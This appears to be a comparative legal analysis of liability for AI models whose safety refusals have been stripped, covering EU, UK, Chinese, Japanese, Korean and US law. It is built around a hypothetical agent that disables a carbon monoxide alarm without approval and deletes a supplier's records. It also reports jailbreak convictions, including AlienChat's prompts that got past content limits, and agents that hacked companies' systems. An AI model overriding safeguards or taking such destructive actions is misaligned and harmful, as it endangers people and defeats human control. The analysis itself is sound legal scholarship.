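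The Directive probably applies to a free release meant to win paying customers, because such a release looks very much like a sponsoring campaign. The draft guidance also states that it does not apply to other EU laws. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* likewise predicts that a model developer will be liable alongside the maker of a product containing its model, unless the model is non-commercial open-source software. But no court has decided whether giving weights away to sell something else is commercial.

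### When a business builds in free software

A business that sells a product containing exempt software is liable for defects in that software, and the volunteers who wrote it are not. If a firm had sold the landlord a building-management assistant based on the volunteers' framework, the tenant could sue the firm over a badly designed approval setting, even though the firm had not written that setting.

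The landlord, however, assembled his agent from free parts. The tenant could argue that assembling the agent made the landlord its manufacturer, even if he downloaded a copy whose safety features a stranger had already removed. Under Article 4, a manufacturer includes anyone who produces a product for their own use. Neither the volunteers' framework nor the hobbyist's model was placed on the market in the Directive's sense, so the landlord's first commercial use of an agent built from them might count as putting a new product into service.

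The landlord would answer that installing two programs is not producing a product, and that if it were, almost every business using free software would be a manufacturer. He would probably win if he had only followed the installation instructions, but his case would be weaker if he had written the code that connected the agent to the alarms.

### Are open weights open source?

Open-source software normally comes with source code that anyone may use and change for any purpose. But many open-weight models come without their training data, under licences that forbid certain uses. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, criticises the AI Act for not defining open-source AI systems precisely. She thinks this encourages developers to release "openish" ones.

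Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a general-purpose model qualifies for the open-source exemptions only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Llama 3.3's licence has such a threshold, at 700 million monthly users, so the model would not qualify even though anyone can download its weights. The developer can keep the training data private, but must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

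A developer that forbids users from removing a model's refusals might lose its exemption under the guidelines. The guidelines allow proportionate safety terms that restrict the *use* of a model where it would pose a significant risk, but they describe modification as a right to alter the model without payment "or other restrictions". Under the Product Liability Directive, however, the same ban is useful evidence that the developer did not consent to the stripping. If the developer instead allowed all modifications and forbade only dangerous uses of a stripped model, it would have permitted the modification itself, which is what matters for consent under the Directive.

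Whether weights count as open source matters less under the Directive than under the AI Act. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, but one reason for requiring source code is to let people change a program, and people who strip safety features from models can change them with the weights alone. Even if a court ruled that weights are not open source, a hobbyist who shared them non-commercially would not have placed them on the market, which is a defence for manufacturers under Article 11. The Directive covers a company that supplies weights commercially whether or not they count as open source.

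### What the AI Act exemptions are worth

The AI Act treats complete AI systems and the models inside them separately. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes Article 2(12), which exempts open-source systems unless they are prohibited, high-risk or covered by Article 50. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exemption "surprisingly limited".

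Article 50 covers systems that interact directly with people, among others. Many agents take instructions through a chat window, so a finished open-source agent will often lose the exemption. The consequences may be minor, because the main duty for such an agent is to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system. The duties for high-risk systems are much heavier, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

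The developer of an exempt open-source *model* doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or provide information to businesses that build on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint an authorised representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

These exemptions do not apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Llama 3.3 took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴, a little under two-thirds of that. The developer of a model above the threshold must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, even if the developer gives the weights away.

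The exemption from appointing a representative could hurt the tenant, who could otherwise sue that representative under the Product Liability Directive. If there is no importer either, she may have to win a judgment in Europe and then try to enforce it abroad. The exemption from documentation may also leave her with less evidence, since a developer ordered to disclose evidence can't provide results from tests it never ran.

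### Open-source software stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to individuals who publish free software without making money from it. An organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use can qualify as an *open-source software steward*, which has lighter duties. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software* (2026), the definition is broad enough to cover the Linux, Eclipse and Apache foundations.

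A steward must document a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that stewards are exempt from administrative fines. A steward's reporting duties depend on what it does for the project. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a foundation that only organises events and collects donations has no reporting duties. One that runs the project's servers must report severe security incidents, and one that provides engineers must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. OpenClaw's foundation, which has full-time staff, could fall into the last group. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) criticises the final guidance for not exempting organisations that provide only incidental support.

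Most of the Act applies from December 2027. Even if it had applied earlier, it might not have prevented the tenant's injury, because no attacker was involved. A framework with an excellent process for fixing security vulnerabilities can still let an agent disable an alarm without asking.

### Five suppliers compared

| Supplier | Product Liability Directive | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
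| Hobbyist who posts stripped weights for free | Exempt | Probably no duties, because stripping takes so little computing | Exempt |
| Company that gives weights away to sell cloud services | Probably covered. **Unsettled:** whether the supply is commercial | Has a model provider's duties, reduced if the model qualifies as open source and has no systemic risk. **Unsettled:** whether a ban on stripping disqualifies it | **Unsettled:** whether the Act covers weights, and whether the company would be a manufacturer or a steward |
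| Foundation that hosts a free framework | Probably exempt. **Unsettled:** how much it can earn from the framework | Usually exempt, unless the framework is a finished agent that interacts with people | Steward, if it gives sustained support |
| Business that sells a product containing the framework | Liable for defects in the whole product | Has a system provider's duties, which depend on the product's use | Manufacturer, with a duty to check the free components |
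| Platform that hosts other people's files | Usually not liable. **Unsettled:** whether a commercial platform is itself a supplier | Not the provider of models that others upload | Probably no duties. **Unsettled:** whether other support would make it a steward |

The company's position under the Cyber Resilience Act is uncertain partly because the Act defines software as computer code. Weights are numbers that a program uses, and it is unclear whether they count as code on their own. If they do, the company might be a manufacturer for its paid products but only a steward for the free weights. The draft guidance treats a company this way when it offers free and paid versions of the same program.

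Under the Directive, an online platform can be liable in the same way as a distributor if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and appears to supply the product, either itself or through a trader it controls. It is liable only if it also fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A site where a hobbyist posts free weights will rarely meet these conditions. The tenant could argue that a commercial site distributes the models it offers for download, but the recitals are more lenient toward a platform that merely connects suppliers and users.

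None of these exemptions protects a supplier from a negligence claim. Article 2(4) of the Directive preserves national claims based on fault or contract, and the other two laws only exempt suppliers from regulatory duties. If a foundation learned that its default settings were letting agents disable alarms and did nothing, the tenant could sue it for negligence, but she would have to prove her case without the Directive's presumptions. A platform may also have protection under the EU's Digital Services Act, which shields hosts from liability for illegal content as long as they don't know about it, or act promptly once they do.

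### Do the exemptions leave victims with nobody to sue?

The European Parliament and Council say the Directive's exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research. Volunteers have no income from their software to pay for damages or insurance. If a business profits by building their work into a product, the victim can sue the business instead. Kazeeva thinks open source needs more protection, at least from the AI Act, which she argues discourages people from contributing to European projects.

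But the victim can sue a business only if one passed the volunteers' work on to the user. The landlord got the framework and a stripped model directly from the internet. If he cannot pay, the victim may recover nothing, because everyone else in the chain could be exempt or have supplied something that was not legally defective. The exemption can also protect the hobbyist who created the danger by removing the model's refusals, while the company that trained the model to refuse dangerous requests may face strict liability.

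Removing the hobbyist's exemption would rarely help the tenant collect damages, because many hobbyists are hard to identify and few could afford to pay. Even with the exemption, she can sue the hobbyist for negligence.

These replies make the exclusion easy to defend for volunteers, but it is much harder to defend for a foundation with paid staff and corporate donors that offers a finished agent to the general public. Such a foundation may be able to afford insurance, and it chooses the default settings for a very large number of people. Under the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, companies can fund a foundation and lend it developers without becoming responsible for its software. They would be liable under the Directive if they sold products containing that software, but not merely because the landlord downloaded it from the foundation.

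Article 8(5) of the Directive lets member states use existing compensation schemes or create new ones for victims who go unpaid because nobody is liable or the liable parties are insolvent. The schemes should preferably not use public money, and member states do not have to offer them. The tenant would benefit only if her country had a scheme that covered her injury.

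## How do the United Kingdom, China, Japan and South Korea differ?

All four countries built their product liability laws around physical goods, while the new European Directive explicitly covers software. A tenant poisoned in London or Tokyo could therefore lose her strict liability claim over the landlord's model because the model might not count as a product, whoever removed its refusals. She would then have to prove that somebody was careless. Britain and China have also used criminal law against people who alter AI models or get around their safeguards.

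### The United Kingdom

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, which it defines as goods or electricity. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a statement on how English law deals with accidental harm from AI. The statement concludes that the Act typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. Where the Act doesn't apply and nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", according to a passage quoted by the law firm Freshfields. The statement does not bind judges, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, but no British court has contradicted it.

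On this view, the tenant can bring a strict liability claim against the maker of the carbon monoxide alarm, which is a physical object, but not against the company that released the model. Her negligence claim against the landlord is much stronger, because regulations in England require landlords to fit carbon monoxide alarms in rooms with a boiler, and he let software switch one off. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that the taskforce also thinks a professional may be negligent for using an unsuitable model or failing to test its outputs. The same reasoning applies to a landlord who downloads a stripped model and gives it the passwords to a building.

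English law, like American law, does not treat the agent as an employee whose mistakes its employer is liable for. But if a human employee had carelessly turned off the approval setting, the landlord would be liable for that person's negligence.

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, is reviewing the 1987 Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) called the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. In October 2026 the Commission opened a consultation, described in its *Product liability*, that proposes counting software and AI systems as products even when people download them. The Commission also wants to clarify who is liable after somebody substantially modifies a product. It expects to make final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them.

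If Parliament did so, the model developer would probably rely on the Act's existing defence that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. Both the Act and the European rules descend from the 1985 directive, so the two sides would dispute, as in Europe, whether easily removed refusals are a defect from the start. The tenant could add that the Act requires courts to consider what people might reasonably be expected to do with a product. The Law Commission wants to keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products, so its reform might not end the dispute.

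However, it would treat some altered products as new. Claims under the Act normally expire ten years after supply, even if the injury happens later, and the Commission proposes to restart that period when a producer substantially modifies the product. It also proposes a presumption of defect for cases that are exceptionally difficult to prove, and compensation for destroyed data. That compensation might help a tenant who lost family photographs, but the Act is designed for consumers, so the heating supplier would probably still have to rely on its contract.

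The Act has no exemption for open-source software, but it does protect people who supplied a product outside any business and made it without a view to profit. If software came to count as a product, a hobbyist who posted weights stripped of safety features for free could use this defence, but a company that gave weights away to attract cloud customers probably could not.

Northern Ireland, unlike the rest of the United Kingdom, is due to adopt the new European Directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. A tenant in Belfast may therefore be able to bring a strict liability claim over software when a tenant in Liverpool could not.

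British law places few AI-specific duties on developers or deployers. In October 2026 a committee of MPs and peers asked for due diligence duties on both (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The government has separately promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches caused by insecure products (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). Such liability might help after an attack, but it may not cover the landlord's case, because the agent used a valid password to delete the supplier's records.

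### Two British offences aimed at image tools

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one. A tool can be a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to cover model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but in late August the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective" (not yet in force), with no starting date.

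Since 29 June 2026, it has also been an offence under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. In October, the Home Office published police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

Section 99 could apply to somebody who strips the safety features from an image model, even if he says he only wanted fewer refusals. It applies if a reasonable person, knowing all the circumstances, would think he had adapted the model for making such images. He has a defence if he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making them without the subject's consent. A developer that trained its model to refuse these requests has some evidence for that defence, but a person who removed the refusals can't rely on that training.

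Neither offence covers stripping safety features in general. The landlord's agent was managing a building, so altering its model would not be a crime under either section. Both sections also protect websites that host a prohibited tool without knowing what it is, if they remove it promptly once they find out.

### China

China's Civil Code makes producers liable for harm from defective products, and the Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale. Neither law specifies whether software is a product. When a user sued over a chatbot's false information about a university, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault.

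The user lost because, according to Beijing Review (2026), the developer had completed the required filing and safety assessment, taken the measures that current technology allowed to keep answers accurate, and properly informed its users. Complying with regulations can therefore help a developer show in a Chinese lawsuit that it took care. But this case was about wrong information from a hosted chatbot. A court might treat downloaded weights differently, since the developer provides no continuing service to the person who runs them.

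If the weights counted as a product, the developer could argue that the defect did not exist when it put them into circulation. As in Britain, the tenant would have to persuade the court that the ease of removing the refusals was itself a defect.

China's main duties for generative AI come from interim measures that took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, even if the service runs on somebody else's model. Providers must deal with illegal content and restrict users who break the law. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. These duties would apply to a business that sold the public access to a model stripped of its safety features. A landlord who runs an agent for his own building probably offers no service to the public, so he would not be covered.

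In China, legal protection specific to open-source AI exists mainly in proposals. Legal scholars have published draft AI laws that would reduce or remove liability for people who share AI freely, on conditions such as explaining its risks. These drafts are not government bills. Under them, a hobbyist who removed a model's safety features and shared it might argue that labelling it "uncensored" was enough to explain the risk. Existing law may already protect him from strict liability, since he did not make the copy for sale.

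### The AlienChat convictions

Two developers launched the companion app AlienChat in 2023, using models trained by others. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that they connected the app to foreign models without a security assessment or registration. They then wrote *system prompts*, standing instructions that a model receives before a user's messages, to get around the models' limits on sexual content.

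Police detained the developers in April 2024, when the app had 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 who paid. *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (The Star, 2026) reports that the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai relied on a sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 of them, or 29%. The court held that the pair had used prompts to get past the model's "ethical constraints". In September 2025 it sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit, according to China Daily.

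Both appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the case in January 2026 but adjourned to get expert opinions on the technology. MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about basic technical issues. No outcome of the appeal has been reported. The OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026), a May entry, still lists the developers as convicted.

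Experts could test whether the developers' prompts caused the obscene material by giving the model the same user messages with and without those prompts. If the model produced about as much obscene material either way, the prosecution would have a weaker argument that the prompts caused it. The users might then have been the main cause, or the foreign model might have had weak limits to begin with.

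The developers did not change the model's weights, which would matter in an American product liability case. But the Xuhui court was deciding whether the defendants had produced obscene material, so it did not matter whether they had instructed the model or retrained it. The conviction shows that people who bypass a safeguard can go to prison in China, but it does not establish who would compensate a poisoned tenant.

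In a later case, six people, including a former game programmer named Zheng, did modify an image model to get past its safety controls, and they sold the results. A court in Zhejiang sentenced all six. The OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026) puts their output at hundreds of thousands of images.

Chinese courts have also treated the person who publishes a model differently from the site that hosts it. In November 2025 a Shanghai court found that a user had infringed copyright in the animated character Medusa. The user had trained image models on the character and published them, according to MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026). The court did not hold the hosting platform liable. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that the platform had a complaints system and copyright terms in its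 user agreement, and that nobody had shown it was at fault. A higher court upheld the result in 2026.

The tenant could cite this case against a hobbyist who published the stripped model, but only as an analogy, because the Medusa models reproduced the protected character directly. The hobbyist's model injured the tenant only after the landlord connected it to an alarm.

### Japan

Japan's Product Liability Act covers manufactured or processed movable property, which in Japanese law means tangible things. It does not cover software alone, but a device can be defective because of a defective program built into it. The tenant would therefore again have a better strict liability claim against the alarm's maker than against the model's.

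Even if Japan extended its Product Liability Act to software, a victim would find it harder to claim over an altered model there than in Britain. The British Act requires the producer to prove that the defect was absent at supply, whereas in Japan the victim generally has to prove that it was already present when the manufacturer delivered the product. An expert could test the model with its original weights, but would mostly find that it refused to disable the alarm.

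The tenant's other option is the Civil Code's general rule on negligence. That rule protects legally recognised interests as well as rights, so the heating supplier may also have a better chance of recovering its financial loss than in England.

Japan has imposed few binding duties on people who run or alter AI. Its 2025 AI promotion law calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties for businesses that do not. Voluntary government guidelines advise companies that use AI to stay within the uses its provider intended. The tenant could still offer these guidelines as evidence of what a careful landlord would have done. With so few binding duties, an open-source exemption would make little difference.

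The economy ministry has convened experts to examine how existing civil liability rules apply to AI. Their work could help judges decide how carefully a business must supervise an agent, but only an amendment to the Act could make software count as movable property.

### South Korea

South Korea's Product Liability Act also covers only movable property, so a downloaded model probably falls outside it. The Act defines a design defect as a failure to adopt a reasonable alternative design, which many American courts also require. If a court did apply the Act, the tenant would therefore have to describe a model whose refusals could withstand deliberate attempts to remove them.

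A reform in force since 2018 made defects easier to prove, but it would not help her much. Courts can presume a defect if the victim shows that she was injured during normal use, that the cause was under the manufacturer's exclusive control, and that such injuries do not usually happen without a defect. Running a stripped model is hardly normal use, and the developer had no control over the landlord's computer. The reform also allowed damages of up to three times the loss when a manufacturer knows about a defect but takes no proper action, and someone is seriously injured as a result.

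South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates businesses that develop AI or use it to provide products and services. They must tell people when a service relies on generative AI, and they have further duties for *high-impact* uses such as medical care and hiring. Developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (about 16 times the estimated figure for Llama 3.3), must also assess and reduce risks.

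The landlord uses the agent himself rather than selling it as a service, so he is probably a user under the Act and not a regulated business. A company that sold stripped agents to landlords would be regulated. The Act has no general exemption for open-source AI, but it may not cover a hobbyist who runs no business. The Act also has no compensation scheme, so the tenant would sue the landlord under the Civil Code's ordinary negligence rule.

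### The landlord's case in each country

"No ruling" means that no reported court decision settles the point for a downloaded model whose refusals somebody removed.

| Country | Is the model a product? | Does stripping free the original developer? | What duties apply to the landlord and the modifier? | Is there open-source relief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (except Northern Ireland) | Probably not, though the Law Commission proposes to include it. **No ruling** | Probably, if the 1987 Act applied and the refusals were sound at supply. **No ruling** | Ordinary care; the landlord's alarm duties; criminal law for certain image tools | No specific exemption, but a defence for non-business, non-profit supply |
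| China | Uncertain; one court treated a hosted chatbot as a service. **No ruling** | Probably, if the model was a product and was sound when released. **No ruling** | Ordinary care; further duties for anyone who offers the model to the public | Mainly in scholars' drafts |
| Japan | No, unless it is built into a device | The product liability law does not apply; negligence might. **No ruling** | Ordinary care; voluntary guidelines | No specific exemption |
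| South Korea | Probably not, unless it is built into a device. **No ruling** | Probably, because she would need a feasible safer design. **No ruling** | Ordinary care; AI Basic Act duties for businesses that supply AI | No general exemption |

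## What would new American statutes change?

American legislators have so far changed little in the rules that decide the landlord's case. Three statutes in force in California and Texas deal with altered or misused AI, but none gives the poisoned tenant a new claim. Several bills would, and they differ mainly over who pays when a developer could foresee the alteration.

### Three statutes in force

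California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This covers everyone who might have contributed to the tenant's injury, including a stranger who stripped the model. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame each other. The landlord therefore can't tell a jury that the agent decided by itself to disable the alarm, but he can say that no reasonable landlord would have expected it to. Because those arguments are so similar, the statute may affect how lawyers phrase a defence more than who wins.

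California's SB 942 comes closest to requiring a developer to act when someone strips a safety feature. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden labels in the images, video and audio their systems create. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the labelling working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed these duties until August 2026. Starting in January 2027, it also bars websites that offer model weights for download from knowingly offering systems that don't add the labels.

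SB 942 would not cover the landlord's agent, because the agent made no images, and only public authorities can enforce the statute. But a legislature could write the same duty for trained refusals. The duty to revoke licences would achieve little for open weights, because a developer seldom learns who altered its model, and revoking a licence does not delete anyone's file. The rule for websites would probably do more, since most people who run a stripped model seem to download it already stripped.

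Texas's HB 149, also in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, among other things. A developer is not liable under the statute merely because another person used its system in a prohibited way. This protects companies when other people strip safety features from their models, but only from penalties under HB 149. The state's attorney general enforces the statute and private people cannot sue under it, so a Texan tenant's negligence and product liability claims are unaffected.

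### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It could also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was distributed, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The bill would cover any suit filed after enactment, even over an earlier injury, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

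Under the bill, a *substantial modification* is a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The developer avoids strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by such a change.

The company that released the landlord's model could rarely use this defence. It knew that people strip models, so it should have anticipated the change. The stripping also wasn't the only cause of the poisoning, because an approval prompt would have prevented it too. A tenant in New York, where *Robinson* protects the maker of a safe product that somebody altered, would therefore have a better chance with the federal claim than with a state one.

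The tenant would still have to prove a defect, and the bill requires her to show a reasonable alternative design unless the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not define that phrase. The requirement also oddly refers to the clause on careless design, not the one on strict liability. The tenant could therefore argue that a strict liability claim needs no alternative design, which would remove her biggest obstacle. The company would answer that Congress could not have meant to make strict liability easier to prove than careless design.

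Under the *AI LEAD Act*, a deployer who makes a "substantial modification" to a product is liable as a developer. The definition excludes anticipated changes, so if everyone anticipates that users will strip safety features, the clause does not cover a landlord who does so. The European Directive's definition has a similar flaw. The Act partly compensates with another clause, which covers a deployer who intentionally misuses a product contrary to its intended use. That clause would be easier to apply if the model's licence forbade stripping safety features.

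If neither clause covers the landlord, he can get himself dismissed from the federal suit as long as the developer is in the case and able to pay. The tenant could still sue him for negligence under state law. If the developer is insolvent or nobody can hold it responsible for the harm, the deployer can be liable in its place. A landlord who downloaded a stripped copy from an anonymous stranger might therefore be liable for the stranger's defective product as well as his own carelessness.

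The bill also counts financial injury as harm, which would help the heating supplier if it is a sole trader. A company might not benefit, because the clause on who can sue lists individuals and attorneys general but not businesses. Before offering a product in the United States, foreign developers such as Z.AI would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. That prediction is hard to assess in advance, though plaintiffs can already bring many similar claims under state law.

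The bill has no open-source exemption, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who codes an AI system for other people to use, whether or not they sell it. The volunteers who wrote the landlord's framework could therefore be strictly liable for a badly designed approval setting. Current American law would almost certainly not hold them strictly liable, and the European Directive exempts them. Their "as is" licence might not protect them against the landlord either, because the bill voids terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Congress could solve most of this problem by limiting strict liability to commercial distributors.

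### A bill that expects developers to foresee stripping

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted bills for state legislatures to copy. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026, would treat the developer of a *frontier model* as its manufacturer. A frontier model is one that can work across at least two areas, such as language and planning, and that could cause death or other serious harm if it ran without meaningful human control.

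A developer would stop being the manufacturer if it proved that someone else had *substantially altered* the model and that the alteration caused the harm. An alteration would not count if the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable" it. Routine retraining would not count either.

This leaves almost nothing of the exception for open weights, because any developer that publishes weights knows it is enabling people to remove the refusals. The exception would mainly help a company if someone stole its closed model and changed it, or altered its model in a way no one had foreseen.

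The tenant would still have to prove a defect under her state's ordinary law, but the court would have to consider a list of factors that would help her. One is whether refusals were "reasonably robust" against foreseeable attempts to remove them by retraining. Another is whether the developer tested what happens when users remove the safeguards from weights it might release. A company that followed the state of the art could still lose. Developers would also have to keep their test results and other records for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. This would weaken the incentive Ramakrishnan describes for developers not to investigate.

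The factors also include whether a person could realistically use a control under working conditions, so a company could not defend itself just by showing that approval prompts existed. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, would be good evidence for a plaintiff on this point. This factor fits the landlord's case less well, because the volunteers supplied the prompts and the company supplied only the model.

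The bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model if their own conduct was a proximate cause of that harm. In Florida, the tenant could then collect her whole loss from a publisher that today would owe only its own share. The bill would also void clauses, like the indemnity in Llama 3.3's licence, that make users reimburse a developer for such claims.

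The bill's findings describe a small number of powerful developers, but its definitions are much broader. A *frontier AI developer* is anyone who used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, or who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. A hobbyist who maintains a stripped copy could count as a manufacturer, alongside the company that trained the original. This closes the gap that the *AI LEAD Act* leaves for people who strip models in predictable ways. But it also gives the hobbyist the same heavy duties as a company worth billions of dollars, including six years of record-keeping.

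Critics can also object that it is unfair to make the developer pay for a defect when somebody else deliberately stripped the model's safety features. Supporters can answer that the developer chose to publish the weights.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is another model bill. It would declare the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American courts have traditionally used for things like blasting. A victim would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill applies only if AI causes one of the following:

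- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months

The tenant's injury is far below these thresholds, but deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. If agents built on the company's models poisoned 500 tenants in different cities in a year, the bill could apply, although the first victim might not know for months that she had a claim.

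Under a separate clause, a developer that releases weights is strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any use of the weights or by any model derived from them. Stripping safety features is no defence, so if somebody removed a model's refusals in the fourth year and used it to knock out a power grid, the original developer would have to pay.

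It is unclear how this clause fits with the general rule, which makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm from their models and has neither a five-year limit nor a foreseeability test. If the open-weight clause replaces the general rule, a company would face less liability for publishing its weights than for keeping them. If it adds to the general rule, the five-year limit has little effect. The bill also never defines the "high-capability" models to which the clause applies. A legislature would need to fix both problems before adopting the clause.

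The bill exempts deployers, distributors, companies that build products on the model, toolmakers and end users, unless they are frontier developers of the model or under common control with one. The exemption covers only claims under the bill, so a person who stripped a model's safeguards to attack a power grid would remain liable under other laws. Victims gain a single wealthy defendant and avoid a long dispute over how to divide liability. But someone who deliberately removes a safeguard faces no additional liability under the bill, and a developer with an excellent safety record is as liable as a reckless one.

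### Bills written after the hacking incidents

After agents broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026, members of Congress proposed bills aimed specifically at agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the act would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents under criminal and civil law.

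Two days earlier, Hawley had described a plan under which a company would have to pay if it designed an agent recklessly, and a user if he deployed one recklessly, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is easier to prove than the intent that existing hacking law usually requires. Someone who strips an agent's safety features, gives it hacking tools and leaves it connected to the internet could well be reckless. A company that only published the weights has a better defence, because its conduct looks careless at most.

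The bill would probably not help the tenant, because the landlord's agent used valid passwords and did not hack anyone. Other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee, including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, were more worried about falling behind China.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by their agents. The tenant is such a third party, but she would have difficulty showing that a model is still the company's agent after a stranger has stripped its safety features and it is running in a volunteer framework.

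### Stopping a release instead of paying for it

Some proposals would let the government intervene before anyone gets hurt. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced one in November, and the three representatives followed it with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that draft with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before each release.

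Requiring approval before release suits open weights, because nobody can recall them after publication. A regulator could assess how dangerous a model would be with its refusals removed before anyone downloaded it. But the regulator would look for risks such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and would be unlikely to block a general-purpose model because a landlord might give it access to an alarm. A tenant harmed as a result would still need liability law to get compensation.

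### Maryland and Illinois

The Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), House Bill 712, would create claims against developers and deployers of generative AI and of *high-impact* systems. The latter include any system that someone could easily modify to perform well at tasks that seriously endanger public safety, a definition that seems written to cover open-weight models. Delegate Grammer introduced the bill in February 2026, and the House sent it to its Judiciary Committee, but there is no report that it passed.

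The claims are hard to prove. The tenant would have to show that the developer was careless, that it knew or should have known of the defect, and that it could have used a practical alternative design without significantly impairing the product's intended use. Read literally, the bill also requires her to prove that the developer *did* account for foreseeable unintended uses, though the drafter presumably meant that it failed to. If the developer tested its model according to industry best practice, reduced the risks as far as possible and disclosed them to users, the model would also be presumed not to be defective.

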